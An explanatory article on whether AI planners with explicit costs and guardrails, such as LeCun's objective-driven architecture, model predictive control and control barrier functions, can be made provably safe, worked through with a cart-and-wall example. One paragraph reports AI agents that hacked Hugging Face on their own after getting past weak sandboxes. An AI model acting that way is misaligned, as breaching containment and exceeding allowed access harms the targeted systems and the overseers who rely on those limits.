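# Do Planning Architectures with Explicit Cost Constraints Make AI Behavior Easier to Guarantee?

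## What does it mean for an AI to plan under explicit costs and constraints?

A planning system uses a model of its environment to predict the results of several possible courses of action, then carries out the one that scores best on a measure its designers wrote down. Engineers have used such systems in robotics and industrial control for decades, and they can prove, under stated assumptions, that a machine will avoid certain kinds of failure.

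Most AI agents of the mid-2020s are instead built around a large language model (LLM), a neural network that produces text and commands to other software one small piece at a time. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, argues that AI should turn to planning, partly because he thinks a system that searches for actions within limits set by people would be safe by design. A very simple machine can illustrate the few concepts needed to judge how far the theorems of control engineering support him.

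### A cart and a wall

A cart rolls along a straight track toward a wall, and its controller has to park it as near the wall as possible without a collision. The *state* of a system is the set of facts that, with the next action, determine what happens next. For the cart these are its distance from the wall, say 10 meters, and its speed, 4 meters per second. Once a second the controller picks an *action*: gain 2 meters per second of speed over the coming second, coast, or brake and lose 2 meters per second. The *dynamics* are the rule that gives the next state from the present state and the action. If d is the distance, v the speed and a the change in speed, then one second later

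- new distance = d − v − a/2
- new speed = v + a

because the cart's average speed during that second is v + a/2.

The planner has only its own version of the dynamics of the cart and track, called a *world model*. Engineers write the model themselves or train a network to learn it from data. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun sums up such a model as "state, action, next state." A model that learns from camera images usually works with a *latent state*, a learned list of numbers that represents the real state.

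People also give the planner a cost and hard constraints to specify what they want. A *cost* is a number that the planner tries to make small, here the distance left between the parked cart and the wall. A *hard constraint* is a condition that every acceptable plan must meet, whatever its cost. The cart's two constraints are that its distance from the wall never falls below zero and that it is standing still when the plan ends.

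In one planning cycle, the controller reads its sensors and estimates the state. It looks three seconds ahead and has three choices in each second, which gives 27 possible plans. The world model predicts where each plan would take the cart. Here are five of the plans.

| Plan | Predicted distance after 1, 2 and 3 seconds (meters) | Final speed (meters per second) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| coast, coast, coast | 6, 2, −2 | 4 | hits the wall |
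| speed up, brake, brake | 5, 0, −3 | 2 | hits the wall |
| brake, brake, coast | 7, 6, 6 | 0 | acceptable, cost 6 |
| brake, coast, brake | 7, 5, 4 | 0 | acceptable, cost 4 |
| coast, brake, brake | 6, 3, 2 | 0 | acceptable, cost 2 |

Only the last three of the 27 plans meet both constraints. The one with the lowest cost begins with coasting, so the cart coasts for one second. The controller then discards the rest of the plan, measures the state again and makes a new plan. Planning over a short horizon, carrying out the first action and planning again is called *model predictive control* (MPC). Each new measurement corrects some of the error in the last prediction.

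A *policy* is a rule, usually a trained network, that maps observations directly to actions without comparing plans against explicit costs and constraints. A policy trained on many runs of the cart might coast at 10 meters and brake at 6, exactly as the planner does, and it would need far less computation. But suppose the cart must now stay at least 3 meters from the wall. An engineer changes one number in the planner. The lowest-cost plan now violates the constraint, so the planner switches to "brake, coast, brake," which stops at 4 meters. The policy contains no such number, so its developers would have to retrain it and then check that it had learned the new behavior.

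LeCun makes the same distinction between kinds of AI agent. *World Models* (2026), his slides for a lecture at Brown University that April, describes LLM-based agents as mapping states to actions with no way to imagine the effects. He added at the lecture that acting without being able to predict the consequences "might be dangerous," according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

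This distinction is less sharp for capable agents. *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety* (Nayebi, 2026) describes a 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues about agents that observe their environment fully and follow a deterministic policy. If such an agent performs well enough on every goal in a sufficiently rich family of multi-step tasks, it must contain a world model, meaning a good estimate of the environment's dynamics. LeCun also acknowledges, in the conversation with Manyika, that some LLM systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best, which he calls a very primitive form of search. A planner still differs in that its world model and its constraints are separate parts, which people can examine and change, and it compares its predictions with the constraints before it acts.

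### LeCun's objective-driven architecture

LeCun set out his design in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. It has the same basic structure as the cart's controller. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), a perception module estimates the state, a world model predicts future states, a cost module rates them, and an actor module looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost and outputs the first action. A short-term memory keeps track of states and costs, and a configurator prepares the other modules for the task. Every module is differentiable, so the system can calculate how a slight change in any action would change the cost. The actor can therefore improve a whole plan in small steps, whereas the cart's planner had to try every combination.

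The cost module has two parts. The *intrinsic cost* measures immediate "discomfort," such as damage to the agent or a breach of a hard-coded rule of behavior. Engineers fix it in advance and training cannot alter it, because a trainable cost might let the agent's behavior drift in a bad direction. The *critic* is a trainable network that predicts the future intrinsic cost. A cart 3 meters from a wall and moving toward it at 4 meters per second has suffered no damage yet, so its intrinsic cost is low, but it needs 4 meters to stop, and a good critic would rate the state as terrible. Because only the intrinsic cost is fixed, a badly trained critic could still rate the same state as fine. The fixed part has also drawn criticism, including from Byrnes in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*.

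In the Brown slides the costs appear under different names. A *task cost* applies to the final predicted state, and *guardrail costs*, which penalize unsafe states, apply to every predicted state along the way. For a plan of three steps the system looks for the actions that minimize

T(s₃) + G(s₁) + G(s₂) + G(s₃)

where s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the predicted states, T is the task cost and G the guardrail cost. The terms for the intermediate states are there for a reason: a delivery robot that reached the right door by way of a crowded flower bed would do very well on T alone.

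An earlier slide deck, LeCun's *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), describes the guardrail terms as immutable and the whole scheme as "identical to Model Predictive Control" (MPC). If so, theorems about MPC are relevant to it, although a penalty that other costs can outweigh is weaker than a hard constraint. The slides also allow for a world that no model can predict exactly, in which case the world model produces a set of plausible futures. The planner can then prepare for the average of these futures or for the worst, and that choice greatly affects what anyone can prove.

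For long tasks, LeCun proposes a hierarchy of planners. In his standard example, a trip from New York University to Paris, the top level determines that the traveler must get to the airport. That becomes the goal of the level below, which plans how to reach the street and get a taxi. Each level has its own guardrails.

### The claim of safety by design

In the 2024 slides, LeCun calls for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning." Fine-tuning means further training an already trained model on examples of good behavior. In a February 2025 talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said that LLMs get their safety from fine-tuning.

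LeCun gave his fullest reasons in a public interview in July 2025, transcribed in dig.watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025). He said an objective-driven system "can do nothing else but accomplish this objective subject to the guardrails." An LLM gets its objective from the prompt, which he considers a very weak specification because its effect depends entirely on how the model was trained. In the planner, a predicted breach of a guardrail appears as a number during the search, before the system acts.

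A further reason, probably the best, concerns situations nobody foresaw. LeCun told Manyika that trainers can fine-tune an LLM on the common questions, but that there is always a long tail of others, where a system that looked brilliant may suddenly produce nonsense. A planner applies the same guardrail to unfamiliar situations as to familiar ones, but it needs a world model that still predicts well in them, which is a demanding requirement.

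LeCun's best-known argument against LLMs is weaker. If each piece of text has a probability e of introducing an error, then an answer of n pieces is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 1 percent and n at 100, that is 37 percent. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that no later piece repairs an earlier one. The second assumption fails when a model checks and corrects its own work. LeCun's planner also feeds each prediction into the next, so its errors can build up too.

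At best, the construction guarantees only that the chosen plan respects the guardrails in the states that the world model *predicts*. For people to be safe, the predictions also have to be close to the truth, the guardrails have to capture what people mean by harm, and the search has to find an acceptable plan in time. LeCun acknowledged in the July interview that how to design or train the guardrails is "not a solved problem," though he thinks it feasible. His examples vary widely in difficulty. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* lists "Don't run people over" and a rule against swinging an arm near people, especially with a kitchen knife in hand. A program can compute the distance from an arm to a person. But nobody has a formula for submission to humans or empathy, the two guardrails that LeCun considers imperative, according to TechSpot's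 *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts"*.

In July 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI hacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own. In Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, LeCun blames badly built sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain such agents, and says, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do." If he is right, the agents had a task but no effective limit on how to achieve it. A planner with a task cost but missing a guardrail would be in the same position. LeCun also now sees some use in fine-tuning. In Seoul that October, he said that developers can fine-tune LLMs, too, against giving dangerous answers, as Park Ji-eun (2026) reported for the Korean outlet iNews24.

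AMI Labs, the company LeCun chairs, is developing planning systems of this kind. In March 2026, Oreskovic (2026) reported that it had raised $1.03 billion in a seed round that valued it at $3.5 billion before the new money. On its website, the company promises "controllable and safe" systems that plan "subject to safety guardrails," for uses such as industrial process control and healthcare, but the site includes no test results or method for achieving this.

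### Four strengths of guarantee

People who call a system "guaranteed safe" may mean very different things, and the cart can show how different.

The strongest guarantee is a proof that assumes an exact model. If the brakes slow a cart by exactly 2 meters per second every second, a cart at speed v needs v²/4 meters to stop. Under full braking, the remaining distance and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so a cart that starts with enough room always has enough. For example, a cart moving at 4 meters per second with 10 meters of room can coast for one second, leaving 6 meters, and still stop in 4. Test runs would add nothing to this proof as long as the brakes match the model.

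If the floor is wet, the brakes take off only 1.2 meters per second every second, and the stopping distance from 4 meters per second grows to 6.7 meters. After its second of coasting, the cart has only 6 meters left, so even with the brakes fully on it hits the wall at about 1.3 meters per second. The cart crashes even though the proof was valid. A proof that allows *bounded model error* covers this case by assuming only that the braking lies somewhere between 1.2 and 2. A planner built on that assumption must prepare for the weakest braking, so it brakes at once and stops with at least 3.3 meters to spare. This is more cautious than necessary on a dry floor, where the same braking leaves the cart 6 meters short of the wall. Someone also still has to justify the figure of 1.2, which would be too high on ice.

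Engineers often cannot identify a worst case, especially for a learned model, and may settle for a *probability bound* instead. Suppose they run the cart 99 times, record how far each actual stopping distance exceeds the predicted one, and take the fifth-largest excess as a safety margin. If the next run is like the 99, in the sense that all 100 were equally likely to come in any order, the chance that its excess is larger than the margin is at most 5 percent. This is the simplest form of *conformal prediction*. *JEPA-Shield* (2026) uses the technique to shield a planner with a latent world model, on the grounds that useful visual predictions are not enough to check physical constraints reliably. The bound depends on how the engineers gathered their sample, so 99 runs on a dry floor give no bound for a wet one. It also applies to one run at a time, so a cart that makes a hundred runs a day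 could exceed its margin five times a day without contradicting the bound.

The weakest is a *test record*, which describes only the runs that were made. Predicting future runs from a thousand runs without a collision requires the sampling assumption again. If the runs were independent and future runs resemble them, the collision rate is below 0.3 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Without that assumption, the record is still evidence, and often very good evidence, but no theorem supports the prediction.

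LeCun's favorite comparison relies heavily on this last kind. In the July 2025 interview, he said an AI system was about as likely to do something dangerous to at least some people as one's next jetliner was to blow up, and he attributed the low risk to the decades engineers have spent making engines and aircraft reliable. His interviewer, Nicholas Thompson of *The Atlantic*, objected that aviation is among the most heavily regulated industries. LeCun answered that AI for medical diagnosis and driver assistance must also pass tests and get official approval, while chatbots do not because their risk of major harm is small. That answer covers products with one narrow job, for which testers can list the conditions to try. For a general-purpose planner, the list has no obvious end, and part of the old record stops applying each time its makers retrain the world model.

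## What does a control barrier function guarantee?

The proof for the cart with exact brakes compared the distance left with the distance needed to stop. A *control barrier function* (CBF) makes the same kind of comparison for machines whose stopping distance is harder to work out. It is a function h of the state that is nonnegative on a set of acceptable states. With a CBF, engineers can ask whether an action available now keeps h from falling too fast, instead of asking whether the machine can stay in acceptable states forever.

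### The condition and the proof

The theory treats time as continuous, so it describes the dynamics by rates of change:

x′ = f(x) + g(x)u

Here x is the state, x′ its rate of change and u the action. The term f(x) is how the state changes when the action is zero, and g(x) is how the action affects each part of the state. For the cart, let p be the distance to the wall, v the speed toward it and u the deceleration, which lies between −u_max and u_max. Then p′ = −v and v′ = −u.

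Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give the standard definition. A smooth function h is a CBF if at every state in the region of interest there is some allowed action for which

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. A common choice is α(h) = γh, with γ a positive constant. The safe set consists of the states where h ≥ 0. Deep inside it h is large and may fall quickly, near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all.

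Suppose a controller always picks an action that meets the condition with α(h) = γh. Then h shrinks by at most the fraction γ per second, which means that

h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt)

If h starts at zero or above, the right-hand side is never negative, so h stays at zero or above. The system therefore stays in the safe set for all time, a property called forward invariance. For other choices of α, the proof uses the fact that the state can leave the safe set only by crossing its edge while h is falling, but the condition requires dh/dt ≥ 0 there. A theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s makes this argument rigorous.

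The guarantee needs two technical conditions. First, the slope of h must not be zero at the edge of the safe set. If the safe set is x ≥ 0 and h = x³, for example, then dh/dt = 3x²x′ is zero at the edge, so the barrier condition is met there no matter how fast x is moving out. Second, the controller's output must vary without jumps, so that the equations of motion have a single well-defined solution.

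Ames and colleagues also state a converse, that h is a CBF on a safe set if the set is closed and bounded, h has a nonzero slope everywhere on the set's edge, and some controller can keep the system inside. The CBF condition is therefore no stricter than it has to be. Some earlier versions required dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere, so a machine could never reduce its safety margin, even far from danger.

### Changing an action as little as possible

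A CBF can supervise another controller. The proposed action u₀ may come from a planner, a trained network or a person, and a safety filter replaces it with the solution of

minimize (u − u₀)² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h), with u an allowed action.

The action u enters the dynamics linearly, so dh/dt is linear in u. Minimizing a squared distance under linear constraints is a *quadratic program* (QP), which computers can solve fast enough to run the filter in real time.

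Under full braking, the cart needs v²/(2u_max) meters to stop. With brakes of 5 meters per second squared, a cart moving at 4 meters per second needs 16/10 = 1.6 meters. Its barrier is the distance it has to spare:

h = p − v²/(2u_max)

(When the cart is rolling away from the wall, h is simply p.) Differentiating gives

dh/dt = −v(1 − u/u_max)

Full braking makes this zero, which satisfies the condition for any α at every state in the safe set, so h is a CBF. With α(h) = γh, the filter requires braking of at least u_max(1 − γh/v).

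Suppose the planner's command is to coast at 4 meters per second and γ is 1. At 10 meters from the wall, the cart has 8.4 meters to spare, so the filter lets it coast. The filter starts braking at 5.6 meters. If the cart were still moving at 4 meters per second at 3.6 meters, the filter would require braking of at least 2.5 meters per second squared, and at 1.6 meters it would require the full 5. Raising γ to 4 delays braking until 2.6 meters, but the cart is still safe.

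Ames and colleagues borrow a distinction from computer science between *safety*, meaning that bad things never happen, and *liveness*, meaning that good things eventually do. A CBF guarantees only safety, so the cart may never reach its parking spot, and a robot that stops permanently behind an obstacle still satisfies the guarantee. A filter can even get in the way of the task. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) is about the unwanted resting points, endless loops and runaway paths that such filters can cause.

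### Why the distance to the wall is not enough

The obvious barrier for the cart, the distance to the wall h = p, fails because the set p ≥ 0 contains states from which every action leads to a crash. Its derivative, dh/dt = −v, does not depend on the action. When the cart is half a meter from the wall and approaching at 4 meters per second, h falls at 4 meters per second whatever the controller does, but the condition with γ = 1 allows only 0.5 meters per second. Raising γ to 8 would satisfy the condition there but not at 0.4 meters at the same speed, and no γ would satisfy it at the wall.

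A common repair is the *high-order CBF*, which applies the condition twice so that the action does appear. For the cart, the first application gives a second function, h₁ = γp − v, which must also stay nonnegative. The second gives the rule

u ≥ 2γv − γ²p

This construction does not ensure that the brakes are strong enough. With γ = 1, a cart at 4 meters and 4 meters per second must brake at 4 meters per second squared, which is within its limit of 5. With γ = 2, a cart at 2 meters and the same speed must brake at 8, so the filter has no solution, although the cart could stop in 1.6 meters. With γ = 3, the supposed safe set even includes a cart 1.4 meters from the wall at that speed, which is bound to crash. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, found the same problem with a simulated car on a race track. Their high-order CBF classed many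 unsafe states as safe because it did not account for the limits on acceleration and steering.

Lin, Pasqualetti and Egerstedt (2026), in *On the Degree of Safety*, distinguish two reasons a filter can have no solution. Either no controller could keep the system in the set, or one could but the designers chose h or α badly. Only the second problem can be fixed by retuning, and it is not always obvious whether to raise or lower a parameter. In their one-dimensional example, halving α leaves the filter without a solution, whereas the cart example fails when γ is too large. The effects differ because a larger α only loosens the condition in an ordinary CBF, but in a high-order CBF it also enlarges the supposed safe set.

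Lin and colleagues also prove that the size of h inside the safe set is largely arbitrary. Given one valid CBF, they can construct another for the same set with any chosen positive values at a finite number of interior points. The cart's h measures its safety margin in meters, but in general a state with h = 10 is not necessarily safer than one with h = 1.

### Theorems that assume their conclusion

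Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, argues that robotics papers often don't check that h is a CBF. Kim caricatures the result as a theorem that assumes some controller keeps the system in a set, then concludes that the system stays in the set under that controller. The theorem is correct but trivial, because it assumes its conclusion. The same assumption would make a cart with ordinary brakes count as safe even if it started at the wall, heading into it at the speed of light.

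To prevent this, Kim distinguishes a *candidate* CBF from a valid one. A candidate is any smooth function that is nonnegative only at acceptable states, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. It becomes valid once someone has shown that, at every state in the claimed safe set, the motors and brakes can produce an action that meets the condition. A guardrail that specifies only a minimum distance between a robot's arm and a person is a candidate.

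Kim also criticizes the use of *passively safe* systems, which stay where they are, or at least in the safe set, when given a zero action, to demonstrate general theorems. A robot whose action directly sets its velocity has no inertia and can stop instantly. Engineers often model robot arms this way because a fast low-level controller makes the joints follow the commanded velocities. For such a model, distance to a fixed obstacle works as a barrier. But researchers may state a theorem for systems in general, test it on a robot without inertia and present the lack of collisions as support for the theorem. Kim does not count the papers that do this, so it is hard to tell how common the fault is, but the simulations show how much inertia matters.

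Kim's trials took place in a square workspace, 10 meters on a side, with ten randomly placed round obstacles of radius 0.4 meters. Kim ran 100 trials for each setting, with random starting points and goals, and updated the controller every 0.01 seconds. The trials covered three systems: a robot without inertia, a three-joint arm modeled without inertia, and a robot with inertia that could accelerate or brake at up to 5 meters per second squared. Each used either a CBF filter or a naive hard constraint, which only required the predicted position to be collision-free one step ahead, or two steps ahead for the robot with inertia.

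The two systems without inertia never collided, under either method or any tuning. The robot with inertia collided in 87 to 93 percent of trials under the naive constraint, depending on its speed limit. In two steps, or 0.02 seconds, a robot moving at 4 meters per second covers 8 centimeters, but it needs 1.6 meters to stop.

With a high-order CBF, the same robot's results depended heavily on tuning. The table gives the percentage of trials that ended in collision. The gain is the constant γ in the cart's rule.

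| Gain | Speed limit 1 m/s | 2 m/s | 3 m/s | 4 m/s | 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 31 | 33 | 32 | 30 |
| 4 | 17 | 68 | 68 | 63 | 60 |
| 5 | 50 | 80 | 82 | 77 | 74 |

The filter found no solution in up to 8 percent of trials. All 25 settings used the same formula, and a paper could have cited the same theorem for each.

Kim warns that the zero collision counts don't prove safety either. A hundred trials without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3 percent. Gains of 1 and 2 have identical results in the table, but for a cart heading straight at a wall, only a gain of 1 is provably safe at speeds up to 5 meters per second, because the rule then never requires braking harder than 5 meters per second squared. With a gain of 2, the filter has no solution when the cart is 2 meters from the wall and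 moving at 4 meters per second.

A revised version of Kim's paper adds a harder test, in which a robot without inertia faces 10 to 20 moving obstacles and standing still is no longer safe. Kim trained one navigation policy in the usual way and another with an extra reward for respecting the CBF condition, then ran each with and without a filter for 500 episodes per setting. Among 20 obstacles, the ordinary policy collided in 19.4 percent of episodes and the one trained with the extra reward in 15.6 percent. The filter cut these rates to 10.8 and 9.8 percent. It helped more than the reward did, but with collisions still occurring in about one episode in ten, it was plainly not backed by a valid CBF. Kim attributes the remaining collisions to the controller acting only ten times a second and to the robot's limited speed, which can make the constraints for several obstacles conflict.

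Kim also mentions that a controller's output must not jump, a requirement QP solvers can violate. Even the cart's filter violates it at one state, when the cart stands still against the wall. There, dh/dt is zero whatever the action, so the QP would let through a command to accelerate into the wall.

### Finding a valid barrier

*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* is the most complete method for finding a valid barrier. It starts from a margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and assigns each state a value:

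V(x) = the smallest margin the system will ever have if it starts at x and acts as well as possible.

For the cart, the best action is full braking, and its smallest distance from the wall is then p − v²/(2u_max). This distance is the value function V, which is the same as the barrier found earlier. Wang and colleagues explain that the states with V ≥ 0 form the largest possible safe set, because every course of action from any other state ends in failure.

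Few systems have such a simple formula for V, so a computer normally has to calculate it on a grid of states. The simplest method starts by setting V equal to the margin at every grid point. It then replaces each value with the smaller of the margin at that point and the highest value of V the system can reach in one time step, and repeats this until the values converge.

The size of the grid limits this method. Wang and colleagues' race car has five state variables (two for position, and one each for heading, speed and turning rate), and their grid of 122 × 82 × 72 × 13 × 17 has about 159 million points. They put the practical limit at about six variables. With 100 grid points per variable, the cart needs 10,000 points, but a quadrotor drone with 13 state variables would need 10²⁶. A grid over a latent state of several hundred numbers is infeasible. Even small problems take seconds to minutes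 to solve, according to *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), and each solution is valid for only one arrangement of obstacles, so a robot that enters an unfamiliar room would need a new one.

*Sum-of-squares programming* avoids the grid. A polynomial that is a sum of squares, such as x⁴ − 2x² + 1 = (x² − 1)², can never be negative. If the dynamics and the constraints are polynomials, a computer can search for a polynomial h together with sums of squares that prove the CBF condition. Ames and colleagues use one such proof to show that the safe set contains only allowed states and another to show that a known controller meets the condition throughout the set. The result covers every state in the set, including those that would fall between grid points. This method also takes much more computation as systems grow. To write a polynomial of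 degree 8 as a sum of squares, the computer has to find a matrix with 15 rows for two variables and 1,820 rows for twelve.

Another approach requires less computation because it does not try to find the largest safe set. Engineers choose a backup maneuver, such as braking to a halt, and simulate it from the present state. That state is safe if the machine would stay within its limits throughout and end in a condition it can hold indefinitely. The computer follows one path instead of filling a grid, and the method automatically accounts for actuator limits. The resulting safe set is usually smaller than the largest one because it leaves out states from which only a different maneuver would keep the machine safe.

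*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this approach on a modified F-16 fighter jet. The model had eight state variables, and the backup maneuver was a level 180-degree turn. Instead of solving a QP, the filter blended the pilot's commands with those of the backup maneuver, giving the backup more weight as the safety margin shrank. In September 2024 the jet completed all 14 test scenarios, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break through an altitude limit or leave the permitted airspace. The jet stayed within those limits, but the load on the pilot exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g because the real actuators behaved in more complicated ways than the modeled ones.

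### From continuous time to time steps

The proof assumes that the controller meets the condition at every instant, but a computer measures the state, chooses an action and holds it until the next measurement. Panja (2024), in *Survey Paper on Control Barrier Functions*, warns that a badly chosen time step can break forward invariance between measurements.

This can happen to the cart even though its barrier is valid. Let γ be 20 and let the filter run ten times a second. The cart is 1.8 meters from the wall at 4 meters per second and needs 1.6 meters to stop, so it has 0.2 meters to spare. The rule u_max(1 − γh/v) gives zero, and the filter lets the cart coast. A tenth of a second later, the cart is only 1.4 meters from the wall. It brakes fully but still hits the wall at about 1.4 meters per second. In continuous time, the filter would have started braking just after the first instant.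 A γ of 5 would have prevented the crash even with the filter running ten times a second. The filter would then have allowed coasting only with at least 0.8 meters to spare, twice the distance the cart travels in one step.

Engineers can instead write the condition for time steps from the start. A *discrete-time CBF* requires an action for which

h(next state) ≥ (1 − c) · h(present state)

with c a constant between 0 and 1. If h is nonnegative now, it will be nonnegative at the next step, and so at every step after that. This proof is simpler than the continuous one, and it suits planners like the one in the first section, whose world model predicts one state after another.

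The optimization gets harder, though, because the constraint applies h itself to the next state and so is no longer linear in the action. Wang and colleagues note that the problem is generally nonconvex, so a solver may return a poor action or miss an acceptable one. The discrete condition also covers only the moments when the controller measures the state. A fast robot could hit a thin pole between two steps even though h is positive at both.

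## What does constrained model predictive control guarantee?

A discrete-time CBF checks only the state that follows an action, so engineers first have to find a function that works at every state in the safe set. Model predictive control needs less preparation because the planner checks a whole plan from the machine's current state, and engineers only have to work out in advance where a plan may safely end.

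### The problem the planner solves

An MPC planner with a horizon of N steps looks for the actions u(0), u(1), …, u(N−1) that minimize

ℓ(x(0), u(0)) + … + ℓ(x(N−1), u(N−1)) + E(x(N))

The *stage cost* ℓ is the cost of one step, and the *terminal cost* E applies to the last predicted state. The plan must also meet these conditions:

- x(0) is the present state.
- Each x(k+1) is the state that the world model predicts from x(k) and u(k).
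- Every action is within the machine's limits, and every state is acceptable.
- The last state, x(N), lies in a chosen *terminal set* S.

The controller applies u(0), measures the new state, moves the horizon forward one step and solves the problem again. The cart's first planner had this form. N was 3, the only cost was the distance left at the end, and S was the set of states in which the cart stands still.

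### Safe only until the plan ends

Without the terminal set, a planner can drive the cart into the wall while meeting every constraint. Suppose again that the brakes can slow the cart at 5 meters per second squared. The planner looks half a second ahead, replans every tenth of a second and requires only that the cart not hit the wall within that half second, and its cost function rewards speed.

The cart is again 1.8 meters from the wall, moving at 4 meters per second, and needs 1.6 meters to stop, so it should brake now. But if it coasts for a tenth of a second and then brakes, it travels only 1.6 meters in half a second and is still short of the wall. The planner therefore accepts that plan, and the cart coasts.

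The cart is now 1.4 meters from the wall and certain to crash, yet the planner still finds an acceptable plan because it looks only half a second ahead. Under full braking, the cart would end that half second 2.5 centimeters from the wall, still moving at 1.5 meters per second. A tenth of a second later, even full braking would take the cart into the wall within half a second, so the planner finds no acceptable plan. The cart crashes, as it did with the badly tuned CBF filter.

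A longer horizon can prevent this. If the cart never exceeds 4 meters per second, it can always stop within 0.8 seconds, so a horizon of 0.9 seconds is enough. That covers one step for the next action and eight to stop. A loaded freight train would need a horizon of a minute or more, and each added step enlarges the problem the computer must solve between measurements.

### Why a plan now means a plan later

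The usual remedy is to restrict where a plan may end. Mayne, Rawlings and colleagues (2000), in *Constrained model predictive control*, distilled the conditions for this from a large literature, and Keviczky (2006), in *Receding Horizon Control*, goes through the proof step by step. The safety part has three conditions:

- S contains only acceptable states.
- Engineers know a *terminal controller* κ that uses only allowed actions in S.
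- From any state in S, κ leads to another state in S.

For the cart, S can be the acceptable states at rest, and κ can be the rule "do nothing."

Suppose the planner has found an acceptable plan u(0), …, u(N−1).

1. The controller carries out u(0). If the world model is exact, the system arrives at x(1), as predicted.
2. The remaining actions, u(1), …, u(N−1), lead through the same acceptable states as before and end at x(N), which is in S.
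3. Add one more action, κ(x(N)). It is allowed, and it leads to another state in S.
4. The result is a plan of N actions that meets every condition, so the planning problem at x(1) has a solution. The same argument works at every later step.

This property is called *recursive feasibility*. The cart's first plan, from 10 meters, was "coast, brake, brake." After the first second, the cart is 6 meters from the wall, and the shifted plan, "brake, brake, coast," would stop it 2 meters from the wall and keep it there. The planner can replace this with a better plan, and here it finds "brake, coast, brake," which parks the cart right at the wall.

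The proof does not depend on the cost, so recursive feasibility holds for any task, including a badly chosen one. This supports LeCun's claim that guardrails can constrain whatever objective people give the system. But the guarantee requires an acceptable plan at the start, an exact world model and constraints that stay the same from one step to the next. For example, if a person steps in front of the cart, the old plan may no longer satisfy the constraints.

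The choice of S also limits what the machine can do. Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues note in *Data-Driven Safety Filters* that a single resting state is a valid but rather restrictive choice. If the cart's plans must end at rest, the half-second planner can't find a valid plan at 4 meters per second, even when the wall is a kilometer away, because half a second of braking slows the cart by only 2.5 meters per second. S could instead contain every state from which the cart can stop in time, with full braking as κ. A one-step horizon would then be enough at any speed. But this S is the largest safe set, which engineers struggle to compute for complicated machines.

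A longer horizon can make up for a smaller S. *Nonlinear model predictive control* (Rawlings, 2025) gives an example with two state variables in which every plan must end exactly at the target. With a horizon of one step, only the states on a single curve have an acceptable plan. With two steps, the states in part of the plane have one, and with three, every state does.

Engineers cannot just use a rough estimate of the largest safe set. *Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control* (2025) points out that an approximate set may contain states from which every action leads out of the set. If it does, the third step of the proof fails.

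### Reaching the goal

A planner can be recursively feasible and still never make progress. Suppose the earlier cart, which can gain or lose 2 meters per second each second, is at rest 4 meters from the wall. The cost for each second is the distance left at the end of that second, plus 2 if the cart speeds up or brakes. The planner looks two seconds ahead, and its plans must end with the cart at rest. Staying still has a total cost of 4 + 4 = 8. Speeding up and then braking brings the cart to 2 meters from the wall, but the total cost is 5 + 4 = 9. The planner therefore keeps the cart still, and because the situation is the same a second later, the cart never moves.

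The terminal cost can correct this. Suppose the engineers know one way to finish the job, which is to speed up, coast and then brake, at a total cost of 5 + 1 + 2 = 8. They let S be the states along this route and set E at each state to the cost of the rest of the route. Staying put for two seconds now costs 8 plus a terminal cost of 8, or 16 in total. Speeding up and coasting costs 6 plus a terminal cost of 2 for the braking that remains, or 8 in total, so the controller starts the cart moving.

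In general, E has to satisfy

E(next state under κ) ≤ E(x) − ℓ(x, κ(x))

at every x in S. In other words, the terminal cost must fall by at least the cost of each step that κ takes. Now compare the shifted plan with the old one. It no longer includes the first step's cost, and the inequality ensures that the extra step at the end adds nothing to the total. The planner's new plan is at least as good as the shifted one, so if J is the lowest cost that the planner can find from a state,

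J(next state) ≤ J(present state) − ℓ(x(0), u(0))

For the cart, J falls from 8 to 3, then to 2 and 0. J can never be negative, so the stage costs must shrink toward zero. If ℓ is small only near the target, the system must approach the target. Full stability also requires that a system that starts near the target stays near it. Proving this requires an upper bound on J, which Rawlings describes as the most involved part of the proof.

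This theorem guarantees the liveness that a CBF doesn't, but only for tasks of reaching a target and staying there. When the cost measures something else, such as a factory's running costs, J may no longer fall at every step, and Rawlings notes that restoring the proof takes extra work. In LeCun's architecture, the critic could serve as the terminal cost because it predicts future cost, but a trained network doesn't automatically satisfy the inequality.

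### When the solver fails

By the theorem, an acceptable plan exists, but the computer still has to find one in time. With a linear world model, linear constraints and a quadratic cost, the problem is usually a quadratic program that solvers handle reliably. For most robots, the problem is *nonconvex*, which means, roughly, that a blend of two good plans can be a bad one. For example, a robot can pass a pillar on the left or right, but the plan halfway between goes into the pillar. A solver that improves a plan by small changes may stop at a *local minimum*, such as the longer way around. It may also get stuck at the pillar and report that no plan exists.

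A suboptimal plan does little to weaken the theorem, because the argument that J falls requires only that the new plan's J be no higher than that of the shifted old plan. A solver can therefore start from the shifted plan, improve it for as long as time allows and then stop.

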